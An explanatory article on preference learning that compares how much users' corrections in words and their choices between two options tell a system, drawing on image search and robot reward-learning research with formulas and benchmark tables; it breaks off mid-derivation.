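# Learning What Users Want from Corrections in Words Rather than Choices Between Two Options

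## Corrections, comparisons and how to measure what they tell

In preference learning, a machine learning system works out what a person wants from their feedback. Engineers use it because people can rarely write down what they want as an exact rule. The most common method, used for search rankings, recommendation systems and chatbots, is to show someone two outputs and ask which is better. An alternative is to let the person say what should change.

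Suppose a user of an online shoe shop has a shoe in mind, and the shop's search system has to find it. The system might show her two shoes and let her click the closer one, or it might show her one shoe and let her type "like this but smaller". Either answer narrows the search, but how much depends less on the words than on how the system interprets them.

### Terms

Intent is what the user wants, including what she has not said. In a shoe search, the simplest model of intent is a target item, one shoe among those in stock. Robots and chatbots have to act well in situations that nobody listed beforehand, so researchers usually model their users' intent as a reward function, a rule that scores outputs by how well they match what the user wants. Many reward functions are weighted sums of features, which are measurable properties of an output such as heel height or speed. A single sentence can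 give evidence about both the target item and the reward function. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) describe a traveller who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight". The request identifies one flight and is also evidence of a general liking for JetBlue, which would matter for the next booking.

A comparison, or pairwise preference, is a user's choice of the better of two outputs, with no reason given. A correction is a message or physical push that shows how an output should change. A critique is a written account of what is wrong with an output, with or without a proposed fix. For example, "the heel looks clumsy" is a critique that doesn't specify which heel would look better. In a demonstration, the user performs the task herself, for instance by guiding a robot's arm through the motion she wants.

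### What a comparison tells

People do not always pick the option they like more. The standard allowance for this is the Bradley–Terry model, which Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe as still the predominant approach. It gives the probability that a user chooses A over B from the difference between their rewards:

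$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If a black boot has reward 2 for her and a brown boot has reward 1, she picks the black one with probability 0.73. A gap of 3 raises that to 0.95, and a gap of zero lowers it to 0.5. Rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73, so comparisons can't determine the absolute level of the scores. Some patterns of choice fit no set of scores, such as when a user tends to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Pukdee and colleagues show that standard training then produces the Bradley–Terry model closest to the observed choice frequencies, though that model can still be wrong about particular pairs.

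Bits measure how much information an answer gives. One bit halves a set of equally likely possibilities, so finding one shoe among 64 takes six bits. A question with two possible answers yields at most one bit on average, though a single answer can yield more. If the system points at one shoe and asks whether it is the right one, a yes gives all six bits, but the chance of a yes is 1 in 64, and a no rules out only one shoe. The average is about 0.12 bits. A question that splits the shoes into two equal halves reaches the maximum, giving exactly one bit whatever the answer.

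The information an answer gives the system is limited by how uncertain the system was about what the answer would be. For a choice among N options, that uncertainty is at most log₂ N bits. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves this for a developer who picks the best of several training runs, where a pick from eight runs conveys at most three bits. Bits measure how far an answer narrows the possibilities, and the same work cautions that a few bits of selection can go with a large difference in score.

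Real clicks fall short of one bit. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, write the information in an answer as a difference:

$$\text{information} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(\text{answer} \mid \text{the user's reward function})\big]$$

Here H is uncertainty in bits. The first term is the system's uncertainty about what the user will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the system knew her reward function, because her answers aren't fully consistent. Suppose she is equally likely to prefer the black boot by one point or the brown boot by one point. The system's uncertainty about her answer is then one bit. But under the Bradley–Terry model she clicks the boot she likes less 27% of the time. That inconsistency accounts for 0.84 bits of the uncertainty, so her click provides only 0.16 bits of information about her preference. If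 the gap is three points instead of one, the click provides 0.72 bits.

A system that chooses its own questions can pick ones that people can't answer. Bıyık and colleagues describe a household robot that has to learn how fast to move, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. The robot could halve the range by asking whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better, but nobody can tell those speeds apart. They also prove that a popular older criterion for picking questions gives its top score to a pair of identical options.

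### What "like this but smaller" tells

Suppose the 64 shoes come in four sizes, four colours and four heel heights, with one shoe for each combination, all equally likely. The shoe on the screen is the third-smallest size. The user types "like this but smaller".

If the phrase means that everything else stays the same, only two shoes remain, the two smaller sizes in the same colour and heel. Narrowing 64 shoes to 2 gives five bits of information. If her silence about colour and heel means nothing, all 32 shoes in those sizes remain, and the message gives one bit, no more than a well-chosen comparison.

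The word "smaller" contributes one of the five bits, because half the stock is smaller than the shoe shown. The other four come from what she did not type, two from her silence about colour and two from her silence about the heel.

Corrections in this example yield five bits on average, not just in the one convenient message, if the user names everything she wants changed and nothing else. This figure can be compared with the limit on comparisons, which is also an average. If the heel shown is the second lowest, what she says or leaves out about size carries 1.5 bits on average, about colour 2 and about the heel 1.5. Some of her messages are longer, however, such as "smaller, in red, with a higher heel".

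The result therefore depends on the convention about silence, and a system can get it wrong in either direction. Suppose she wanted a lower heel as well and mentioned size first because it bothered her more. A system that takes silence to mean "the same" rules out all but two shoes, and hers is not one of them. A system that makes the opposite mistake keeps 32 shoes when she meant two. It then needs four more good two-way questions, but it has not ruled out her shoe.

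Fashion data suggest that people don't follow any convention reliably. *FaD-VLP*, a fashion search and captioning system from 2022, encountered captions that name a single difference ("is sleeveless") between two garments that differ in several ways. *FIRE-CIR* (Gardères, Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) reports that current image-search models also often fail to reason about what to preserve and what to change.

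Silence about a feature may also mean that the user does not care about it. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea in a game where a human teacher watched a learner collect coloured shapes and then sent it chat messages. One program, the "literal" learner, used only what a message stated. The "pragmatic" learner also marked down every feature the teacher had left out, on the assumption that people mention what matters. Playing live with people, the literal learner reached 34.7% of the highest possible score and the pragmatic one 42.8%. Human learners reached 44.3%, with the help of a running score that the programs could not see. Unlike the literal learner, the pragmatic one also took a bare mention such as "pink circles" as praise, so the whole gain cannot be credited to how it interpreted silence. Still, the result is decent evidence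 that a system loses useful information when it ignores what people leave unsaid.

### Feedback as a choice from a set

The shoe example treats a message as evidence because the user could have typed something else. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, turned that idea into a general account of feedback. Whatever a person does, they model it as a roughly rational choice from a set of options. Two ingredients define each kind of feedback: the set C of things the person could have done, and a grounding function ψ that translates each of them into behaviour that the reward function r can score. The probability of choosing option c is then

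$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

where β says how reliably the person picks the best option. (If an option could stand for several behaviours, the formula uses their average reward.) With two options and β equal to 1 this is the Bradley–Terry model. The system runs the formula backwards with Bayes' rule, raising its estimate for reward functions that make the observed choice likely.

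| Feedback | What the person could have done instead | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picked the other output | The output picked |
| Demonstration | Performed the task in any other way | The performance itself |
| Physical correction | Pushed the robot to any other position | The robot's motion, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switching the robot off | Left it running | The motion so far, then standing still |
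| Words | Given any other instruction that fits the task | Any behaviour consistent with the words, all equally likely |

For words, C is everything that the person could have said. This raises the limit on how much information one choice can carry. A choice among a thousand possible messages can carry almost ten bits, more than the shoe search needs. The alternatives also explain how people understand more from a sentence than its literal content. A robot that stands still literally obeys "do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Jeon and colleagues point out that their formula accounts for this because it weighs the sentence against its alternatives. For language, the formula is equivalent to the rational speech acts model, a standard account in linguistics of how listeners infer what speakers mean.

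The same formula can yield the "all else the same" convention for the shoes. Suppose a user wants one of the 32 smaller shoes and can choose from sixteen phrases. One is the plain "like this but smaller", and the other fifteen each add a colour and heel combination other than the one shown. Each phrase's score is the chance that a random shoe fitting its literal words is the one she wants. The plain phrase scores 1/32, and a fuller phrase that names her combination scores 1/2, so a user who wanted another colour or heel had a much better phrase available. When the system receives the plain phrase, the probability that she wants the colour and heel shown therefore rises from 6% to 40% if β is 10, and to 99% if β is 20.

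If she never thought of the fuller phrases, anyone who wanted a smaller shoe would have typed the plain phrase, and the right figure is still 6%. The other 93 percentage points come from fifteen sentences she never considered. In a comparison the options are on the screen, but for a correction in words the system's designer has to guess them, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inference worse.

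Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied the effects of such wrong guesses. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts because the flashy packet is the only one she noticed. A robot that assumes she saw both packets concludes that she likes flashy packaging and fewer peanuts. In simulations with demonstrations on small grids, the median loss in performance was zero. In the worst class of error, though, the robot could infer the opposite of the true preference. A robot that assumed too few options tended towards overconfidence, and one that assumed too many tended towards underconfidence. The shoe system assumes too many options but is overconfident, because each extra phrase is a precise one that the user seems to have turned down.

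People also leave things out to save effort. *PleaSQLarify*, a 2026 system for querying databases in plain language, uses a version of the rational speech acts model in which the probability of an utterance falls as the effort of producing it rises. It draws on older research on conversation, which found that speakers often start with a minimal description and add detail only when the listener needs it. If users correct search results in the same way, what they leave out is probably least informative in the first correction of a series, where a five-bit interpretation is most tempting.

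Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, examine whether it is safer for a robot to take demonstrations literally or to assume that people are trying to teach it. Someone teaching a robot that grass is fine to walk on will deliberately cross the grass. A robot that expects teaching will therefore infer from a walk along the pavement that grass is off limits, when the walker may simply have had no preference. They prove, under mild assumptions, that a robot that wrongly expects teaching never does better than one that wrongly takes a teacher literally. In data from 60 people on small grid tasks, the robot that took behaviour literally inferred the rewards at least as well as the one that expected teaching, even when people were trying to teach.

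That seems to conflict with the game with coloured shapes, where the pragmatic learner won. The most likely explanation is that chat messages are meant to inform far more than footsteps are, and that the pragmatic learner reduced the weight of unmentioned features only gradually. A system that lowers the odds of a red shoe can recover from a mistake, unlike one that deletes every red shoe.

A correction can also lose its advantage if the system records only that the corrected output is better than the original, because that is just a comparison and gives at most one bit of information. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that, under its definitions, comparisons constrain a reward function more tightly than corrections do, because they can involve any two robot motions, while a correction relates only motions with the same starting point.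 The theorem covers corrections made without words and considers all possible feedback of each kind together, so it does not establish whether one correction in words is more informative than one choice between two options.

### Per message, per minute, per unit of effort

Even a correct count of bits per message leaves out the time each message takes. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, timed people judging whether words are positive or negative. Labelling one word took 4.37 seconds and could convey at most one bit. Picking the most positive of four words and labelling it took about 6.5 seconds and could convey at most three bits. In simulations, the second task needed 468 answers to reach 75% accuracy, while the first needed 1,310. At the measured speeds, that is roughly 51 minutes of work instead of 95.

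More informative feedback doesn't always teach the system faster. Picking from ten words taught it more per question than picking from three, but less per second, because each extra word in the list added 0.63 seconds while the most information a choice can give grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. No such law covers typed corrections, but they involve the same tradeoff, since a longer message is worthwhile only if it adds enough information to justify the time spent typing it.

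*LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct measurement of words against comparisons. It used a language model to turn a user's free-form remarks into preferences between results already seen, on problems such as designing a car body or setting a room's climate. One message per round could do better than 8 to 16 comparisons per round. The lead was largest in the first rounds and shrank as comparisons accumulated. Jeon and colleagues had found a similar pattern with demonstrations, which were the best thing to ask for early on, while comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. The remarks in *LILO* included more than corrections, since users could also describe their overall goals. The users were also language models given an exact written description of what they were supposed to want, which most people don't have.

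Effort is the hardest of the three to measure. Researchers who study people working alongside robots have measured it as the number of answers, the time per answer or the mental load, according to *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for effort from the information each question provides, and have the robot stop asking once no question provides enough information to outweigh the penalty. This works if effort and information can be put on the same scale. Kobalczyk and colleagues concede that there is no straightforward way to compare the effort of writing a remark with that of judging a pair. A user comparing two shoes only has to recognise the better one, but to correct a shoe she has to know what is wrong with it and have a word for it, and people who judge well often cannot name their criteria.

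## Image search by "like these, but more formal"

In relevance feedback, an image search method dating from the 1990s, the user marks some results as relevant and others as irrelevant, and the system re-ranks the images accordingly. Users only have to click, without describing what they want, but each mark applies to the whole image. If a shopper marks a brown lace-up boot as irrelevant, the system can't tell whether she objected to the colour, the laces or the height.

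The usual way to guess what a user wants is to train a classifier, a program that learns to separate the images she liked from those she rejected using low-level measurements such as texture and colour. With only a few marks, many rules separate the two groups equally well. If she liked two pointed black shoes and rejected two round brown ones, "black" and "pointed" both explain her marks, and so might patterns in the texture that no person would notice. Some systems let users mark one image as more relevant than another, but this pairwise comparison also leaves out the reason.

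### How WhittleSearch uses a remark

*WhittleSearch* (Kovashka, Parikh and Grauman, 2015) lets users describe how an image search result differs from what they want. A user might say she wants shoes like these but more formal. She picks the property from a fixed list of attributes, which are features that people can name. The list for shoes had ten, including shininess, heel height and sportiness.

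Before anyone searches, the system has to learn what each attribute looks like. For formality, annotators see pairs of shoes and say which is more formal, or that the two are equal. Up to five people judge each pair, and the researchers keep the pairs on which most of them agree. The system computes a formality score for any shoe as a weighted sum w · x, where x lists the shoe's texture and colour measurements. It chooses the weights w to satisfy as many of these conditions as possible:

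$$w \cdot x_i > w \cdot x_j \quad \text{if annotators judged shoe } i \text{ more formal than shoe } j$$

WhittleSearch also relies on pairwise comparisons, but each one concerns a single named property, and the annotators make them once for all later users. The resulting scores are rough. On about 200 test pairs, they ordered the two images differently from the annotators for 23% of shoe pairs, 30% of face pairs and 33% of outdoor scene pairs.

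During a search, each remark becomes a constraint on the target. If the user asks for something more formal than the shoe on the screen, the system estimates, for every shoe in stock, the probability that it really is more formal. The estimate depends on the difference between the two formality scores, through the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. The system then multiplies the probabilities for all the remarks so far and sorts the stock by the result:

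$$\text{relevance}(I) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(\text{image } I \text{ satisfies remark } t)$$

Suppose she has asked for "more formal" and "less shiny". A shoe with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 of meeting these requests gets a relevance of 0.72. Another that is just as likely to be formal enough but is probably too shiny, with 0.9 and 0.2, gets 0.18, so it ranks lower but stays on the list. She then comments on the new results, and these comments are added to her earlier ones. She can set a range for heel height by asking for a higher heel than on one shoe and a lower heel than on another.

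WhittleSearch infers nothing about attributes the user doesn't mention, which is the cautious reading of "like this but smaller" in the 64-shoe example. It also ignores what her choice of shoe and attribute to comment on might imply. A user who sees 16 shoes and can call her target more, less or equally strong on ten attributes has 480 possible remarks, so her choice of remark could convey almost nine bits. But the system uses only the "more", "less" or "equally", which conveys at most 1.6 bits. In separate work, Parikh and Grauman tried to recover some of the remaining information. If she says her target is less shiny than one shoe when an even duller shoe is on the same page, the target is probably not duller than the second shoe, or she would have compared it with that one instead.

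### Remarks against clicks

Kovashka and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback on 14,658 shoes, 2,688 outdoor scenes and 772 photographs of eight people. The target in each search was a random image. For these tests, they simplified the ranking by scoring each image on the number of remarks it satisfied. The table shows how well the top 50 results agreed with a ranking based on human judgements of similarity to the target, where 1 is perfect agreement. Simulated users gave the feedback in 100 searches.

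| Images available for feedback | Shoes: remarks / clicks | Faces: remarks / clicks | Scenes: remarks / clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the target | 0.39 / 0.12 | 0.60 / 0.39 | 0.53 / 0.18 |
| Far from the target | 0.29 / 0.05 | 0.41 / 0.21 | 0.27 / 0.18 |
| Half close, half far | 0.40 / 0.27 | 0.58 / 0.64 | 0.52 / 0.32 |
| Neither close nor far | 0.38 / 0.06 | 0.52 / 0.15 | 0.40 / 0.11 |

Clicks worked best when the user had both good and bad examples to mark, because a classifier needs both. In that case, they beat remarks on faces. The collection had only eight people, so marking another photograph of the right person removes most of the uncertainty, while "chubbier" and "younger" don't identify anyone.

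The simulation favours remarks because it generated them from the same attribute scores that the system uses for ranking, with some noise added, so the simulated user and the system always used the same definition of "formal". The test with human feedback is therefore more informative, though it covered only 16 targets per dataset. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, supplied eight pieces of feedback per target. Remarks performed better on shoes and faces and about equally well on scenes. Kovashka and colleagues suspect that people were unsure what some scene attributes meant, such as the amount of perspective.

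Remarks take little extra time when the system poses the question. Users took 6.4 seconds to say whether the target had more or less of an attribute than a given image, and 5.5 seconds to say whether it was similar. Users need longer if they have to find an image worth commenting on and pick an attribute themselves.

### When the system chooses the question

Users who choose their own remarks can choose uninformative ones. In one search, a user said that the target shoe came less far up the leg than a boot, which is true of most shoes. In Active WhittleSearch, the second version of the system, users instead answer questions that the system selects. The search works like Twenty Questions, except that every question is a comparison, such as whether the target is more pointed than the shoe on the screen, less pointed or equally pointed.

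Before a search, the system sorts the images by each attribute and takes the middle image as that attribute's pivot. If the user answers "more", the next pivot for that attribute is the middle image of the upper half, and later answers halve the remaining images in the same way. If the user answers "equally", the system stops asking about that attribute.

With ten attributes, the system has up to ten pivots to choose from at each step. For each pivot, it calculates how much uncertainty would remain about the relevance of every image after each possible answer, and weights those figures by how likely each answer is. It then asks the question with the lowest expected uncertainty. To predict the answer, it assumes that the top-ranked image is the target. Considering only pivots also makes the method fast enough for live use. Choosing a question about shoes took 0.05 seconds, compared with 656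 seconds for a search through every combination of image and attribute.

With simulated users, the target image reached the top 40, roughly one page of results, after 12 questions for shoes, 10 for scenes and 4 for faces. A simpler system, which asked about a random attribute of the image currently ranked first, needed 21, 21 and 9. If every answer exactly halved the remaining candidates, narrowing 14,658 shoes to 40 would take nine questions, so 12 is close to the best that yes-or-no questions could achieve.

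Kovashka and colleagues also tried deleting every image on the wrong side of each answer. This removed the target image in about 93% of searches. Errors compound quickly under this rule, so twelve cuts that are each right 80% of the time would keep the target in only 7% of searches. This is strong evidence for letting a correction lower an image's odds without ruling it out.

The active version did less well against people who chose their own remarks. In 20 shoe searches, each repeated by five workers, it took less of the users' time, and after the first two rounds it reduced the system's estimate of its uncertainty faster, but it left the target slightly lower in the ranking. The workers were also less sure of their answers, probably because people who choose for themselves comment on the most obvious difference. Questions that people can't answer were also a problem for Bıyık and colleagues'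 household robot. In the one search where all five workers agreed on every answer, the active version did better. Which version is better also depends on how long users take to look through a page of results, since better rankings save slower users more time.

### From ten attributes to free text

Ten attributes cover little of what people notice about shoes. *Dialog-based Interactive Image Retrieval* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2018) replaced the list with users' own descriptions. The system shows one shoe at a time, and the user types how the shoe she wants differs from it. In one example, two flat white clogs were alike on most of the listed attributes, and an annotator told them apart by the holes on the top.

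Training such a system takes more conversations than people can readily supply, so Guo and colleagues built a simulated user. They collected 10,751 remarks from people who saw two shoes and completed a sentence beginning "Unlike the provided image, the ones I want". Most remarks were four to eight words long, and nearly two thirds combined several differences. When the two shoes had little in common, people often ignored the provided one and described only the one they wanted. The simulated user is a neural network trained on these remarks to describe how any two shoes differ. It has no memory of earlier turns, and human raters scored its remarks below those of real people.

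The search system turns each shoe and remark into a list of numbers, merges it with the lists from earlier turns, and shows the shoe in stock whose numbers are closest to the result. It first learns to bring the merged list closer to the target's numbers than to a random shoe's. Then it trains by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for ranking the target highly at every turn. The simulated user always gives the same remark about the same two shoes, so the system can play out the rest of a search for each shoe it might show next and learn to show the one that leads to the best ranks. That shoe may not be its best guess at the target, because another may prompt a more useful remark.

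To compare free text with attributes, Guo and colleagues trained the same kind of system on computer-generated phrases such as "more shiny". They tried one phrase per turn, three phrases (about as long as an average free remark), and all ten. In tests with simulated users, free text produced better rankings than any of these, even when they replaced the original attribute scores with more accurate ones from a neural network. Ten phrases already cover the whole list of attributes, so free text must have gained by describing things outside the list or by being more specific about things on it. For example, "has a zebra print" narrows the search far more than "more shiny", which only gives a direction. The result calls for some caution because the simulated user and the search system both process images with the same pre-trained network, ResNet-101, which may make the simulated remarks easier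 for the system to use than a person's.

Results with real people were weaker. Guo and colleagues report the rank percentile, the share of the stock that ranks below the target. With simulated users, it reached 98% after two turns. In 50 searches by real users, it averaged 89.9% after five turns, against 70.3% for WhittleSearch. In the test stock of 4,658 shoes, about 470 would rank ahead of the target with free text and 1,380 with WhittleSearch. The difference is large, although neither system would typically have put the shoe on the first page. Free text does not account for all of it, because the newer system also had a neural network to process images. The comparison with simulated phrases is better controlled.

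Free text also introduced new problems. The system responded poorly to rare words such as "slouchy", and it sometimes stopped applying earlier requests. In one search, it followed a request for yellow accents in the next turn but not later on.

### A reference image and one sentence

Much of the later research gives the system a single attempt. In composed image retrieval, the query is a reference image plus a short text describing how the target differs from it. Most systems build on a model such as CLIP, which turns images and texts into lists of numbers so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists. The simplest method adds the reference image's numbers to the text's and finds the image whose numbers are closest to the sum. Mahadev, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that this method scores only 4.4% on *PinPoint*, a benchmark from Pinterest.

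Other methods train a model on triplets, each with a reference image, a text and the correct target image. Labelling triplets by hand is slow, so developers collect or generate them automatically. MagicLens, for example, was trained on 36.7 million triplets mined from the web, according to *Graded-Relevance Composed Multimodal Retrieval for E-commerce Visual Search at Scale* (2026).

Several recent systems turn the correction back into a plain description. A multimodal language model, which takes images as well as text, uses the reference image and the instruction to describe what the target should look like, and the system searches with that description. ASAP-CIR, the system in *From Transformation to Target State* (2026), averages three descriptions of the whole target and gives them 90% of the weight on fashion queries. *Optimizing VLP-aligned Multimodal Intent Representation with Correct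 Visual Instantiation* (2026) has the model reason explicitly about which objects and details to preserve and which to change. In writing the description, such a system has to decide what to do about details the user didn't mention, and the search can't correct a mistake in the description.

Systems can also check their results. In the version Mahadev and colleagues tested, a language model receives the query with each top result and answers whether the result is relevant. The system then re-sorts the results by how likely the model is to answer "yes" rather than "no".

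The main benchmarks measure success differently. FashionIQ, which covers clothes, and CIRR, which covers everyday scenes, check whether one labelled target appears near the top of the results, as *Training-Free Pseudo-Fusion for Composed Image Retrieval* (2026) explains. CIRCO, which also uses everyday photographs, is scored by mean average precision, which is high only if the correct images come near the top and ahead of the wrong ones. PinPoint and i-CIR use the same measure. Psomas, Retsinas and colleagues (2025) built i-CIR around particular objects, such as the Temple of Poseidon, in *Instance-Level Composed Image Retrieval*. The scores for the three older benchmarks (FashionIQ, CIRR and CIRCO) come from Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *A Sanity Check on Composed Image Retrieval*.

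| Benchmark | Correct images per query | Measure | Best system tested | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionIQ | 1 | Target in the first ten | SPN4CIR | 56.4% |
| CIRR | 1 | Target ranked first | SPN4CIR | 56.5% |
| CIRCO | 4.5 (average) | Mean average precision, first five | SPN4CIR | 21.8% |
| i-CIR | 5 (median) | Mean average precision | BASIC | 34.4% |
| PinPoint | 9.1 (average) | Mean average precision, first ten | MMRet with a yes/no check | 29.0% |

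In September 2026, *Graded-Relevance Composed Multimodal Retrieval* compared its system with others on FashionIQ. SPN4CIR, from 2024, was still the strongest of the peer-reviewed systems trained on labelled triplets in that comparison. Percentages in different rows aren't comparable, because the measures and image collections differ.

The FashionIQ and CIRR scores are weak evidence of how well systems understand "like this". Psomas and colleagues searched with the text alone, with the image alone and with mixtures of the two. On both benchmarks the text alone beat the image alone, and adding the image raised mean average precision by only 3 points on CIRR and 5 on FashionIQ. On i-CIR the gain was 14.9 points. Their own method, BASIC, adjusts an image's similarity to the reference and its similarity to the text, then multiplies the two so that a result has to match both.

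Some ordinary corrections remain difficult even when only one image fits. Liu and colleagues used an image generator to build 1,200 queries in six categories, controlling the differences between the pictures so that the right answer was clear. SPN4CIR ranked the right image first for 77% of queries that asked for a change to something in the picture, but for only 13% of those that asked for something to be absent. The best of 11 systems reached 17.5% on absence queries, so these systems would rarely have ranked the right image first for a shopper who typed "like this but without the strap". All 11 date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

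Results also depend on how a query is worded. PinPoint has six paraphrases of every query, such as "make it blue" and "change the color to blue". The top system scored 29% overall, but its scores on the best and worst paraphrases of the same query differed by 19 points on average. Mahadev and colleagues note that this gap grows as systems improve, and suspect that the better ones overfit to particular phrasings. The growth may be partly an artefact, since a system that rarely finds anything has little room to vary. The simple method of adding image and text scored 4.4% with a gap of 11 points, so it was less consistent relative to its score.

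### When many images fit the words

Many items in stock may fit a request for something more formal, but FashionIQ and CIRR accept only one image as correct. Each example consists of two similar images, paired automatically, and a description of how they differ. Other images may fit that description just as well. If a system ranks another suitable shoe first, the benchmark counts that as an error. Training on the same labels also teaches systems to avoid good answers.

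Newer benchmarks label more of the correct images. CIRCO labels an average of 4.5 per query. For i-CIR, Psomas and colleagues gave each object its own small collection so that annotators could check the images by hand. PinPoint adds an average of 32.8 images per query that look plausible but are wrong. These matter because a test that only checks for a correct image in the first ten results gives two correct images and eight wrong ones the same score as ten correct ones. On PinPoint, the best system without a yes/no check returned such wrong images about 9% of the time.

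Allowing several correct answers still doesn't cover the vaguest requests. Language models proposed about 12,500 queries for PinPoint, and human raters rejected 37% of them as ambiguous or incorrect. "Make it better" was too vague to include, though a real customer might type it. In a shop, many products also satisfy a request only in part. *Graded-Relevance Composed Multimodal Retrieval* argues that the order of these partial matches determines the customer's experience, and that right-or-wrong labels can't capture that order.

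A system can also ask what the user meant. *Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction* (Tran, Le and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for when to ask. Using past queries with known targets, the system learns how far down its ranking it must go to include the target 90% of the time. For a new query, it collects candidates on the same basis. If there are five or fewer, it shows them. Otherwise, it asks the question it expects to narrow the set most, such as whether the background should stay the same. The principle is the same as in Active WhittleSearch, except that a precise request triggers no question. The paper's result tables are labelled as placeholders, so this is still an untested design.

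The user can also correct the next result. Liu and colleagues tested this over up to five rounds, using a language model as the simulated user. The model compared a description of the target with one of the current top result and described how they differed. On CIRR, SPN4CIR had ranked the target first for 56.5% of queries in the first round, 84.3% by the third and 91.3% by the fifth. On FashionIQ, the share of queries with the target in the top ten rose from 56.4% to 82.3% over five rounds.

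Extra attempts alone don't explain the improvement. With another system, SPRC, the target's average rank on CIRR improved from 6.2 to 1.5 when each round brought a new remark, but worsened to 9.6 when the simulated user repeated its first remark. Liu and colleagues also ran 50 difficult searches per benchmark with real people. On FashionIQ, the target started at an average rank of about 2,400 and rose by roughly 2,000 places, whether the user was real or simulated. People sometimes did worse than the simulation because their remarks were shorter.

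In all of these experiments, the feedback is based on a known target. The Mechanical Turk workers had a picture of it, and the simulated users drew their remarks from it. Scoring is easy because the researcher only has to look up where the target ranks. This setup also suits some real tasks. In *From A Glance to "Gotcha"*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2020) had in mind a witness trying to find a suspect's face in a database. They tested their system on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities and scored only the rank of the one target, even though as many as 358 photographs had exactly the same labelled attributes. This scoring is fair for the witness's task, because a different person with the same nose and hair is the wrong answer.

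A shopper may have no such image in mind. She may want something to wear to a wedding and change her idea of it as she sees what is in stock. Kovashka and colleagues expected such users to prefer choosing their own remarks, but their experiments used fixed targets. When intent is open-ended, there is no target image whose rank can be checked, so researchers have to ask people whether the results are good. Kovashka and colleagues took a step toward this by having a separate group of workers judge whether any of the top ten shoes was "very similar" to the target. In a stock of 1,000 shoes, Active WhittleSearch needed an average of 1.9 questions to find one. That is far fewer than it takes to locate one exact shoe in the full stock, and a very similar shoe would be enough for many shoppers.

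## Remarks against choices in teaching a robot

A robot that fetches a spoon has no target image to look for, so researchers usually have it learn a reward function from the user's choices between pairs of movements. *Optimizing Robot Behavior via Comparative Language Feedback* (Tien, Yang et al., 2024) points out that some pairs are hard to choose between. One movement may be fast but pass close to fragile objects, while the other is slow but keeps clear of them. A user who wants both speed and distance has to trade one against the other, and her choice doesn't show how she weighed them. In words, she could ask the robot to keep the fast movement but stay farther from the objects.

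Members of that group later tested remarks against choices with real users. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024), people taught a robot arm with remarks such as "move farther from the stove" and with choices between two movements. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added more simulations and a way for the robot to decide which movement to show.

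### Teaching the robot what remarks mean

Before the robot can learn from remarks, it has to learn what they mean. Yang and colleagues trained it on examples that each consisted of two recorded movements, A and B, and a sentence about how B differs from A, such as "move faster". That sentence fits whenever B is faster, even if the user prefers A, so it doesn't express a preference.

A neural network turns each movement into a list of numbers, φ, and a language model called T5 turns the sentence into a list of the same length, ψ. Training adjusts both until the step from A to B points in the same direction as the sentence. The loss to minimise is

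$$L_{\text{align}} = -\log \sigma\big(\psi \cdot (\phi_B - \phi_A)\big)$$

where σ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley–Terry model. If the step and the sentence point the same way, the product inside the brackets is positive and the loss is small. If they point in opposite directions, the loss is large. A second term keeps the numbers themselves small, because the networks could otherwise reduce the loss just by inflating them.

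Yang and colleagues then checked how often the product had the right sign for new movements and sentences. It did for 84.9% of examples in a simulated cube-lifting task and 82.9% in a simulated button-pressing task, compared with 50% for guessing.

Movements and remarks are represented in the same space, so the robot can add them. If the remark is "faster", the sum φ + ψ marks where a similar but faster movement should lie. In the simplest use of this, which is much like the search for shoes, the robot searches a set of recorded movements and performs the one closest to the direction of the remark. In simulations, the movements improved over 15 rounds but fell short of the best one available. The robot doesn't store a remark after acting on it, so it can cycle among good movements.

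### Learning a reward function from remarks

A reward function lets the robot combine everything the user has said. She watches one movement, φ, and makes a remark, ψ. The robot then constructs an imagined improved movement, φ + ψ. No robot has performed it, and perhaps none could, because it exists only as a list of numbers. The robot treats the remark as a choice of the imagined movement over the real one:

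$$P(\text{improved over shown}) = \sigma\big(r(\phi + \psi) - r(\phi)\big)$$

The first loss, which Yang and colleagues call explicit, is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all remarks. Used alone, this loss turns each remark into a comparison, but a cleaner one than a choice between two random movements, because the imagined movement is meant to differ from the real one in only one way.

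The second loss, called implicit, uses the fact that the user could have said something else. For each remark, the robot draws k other remarks from a stored list, such as "move faster", and imagines what each would have led to. It assumes that the user prefers the result of her own remark to all of these:

$$L_{\text{implicit}} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log \sigma\big(r(\phi + \psi) - r(\phi + \tilde\psi_j)\big)$$

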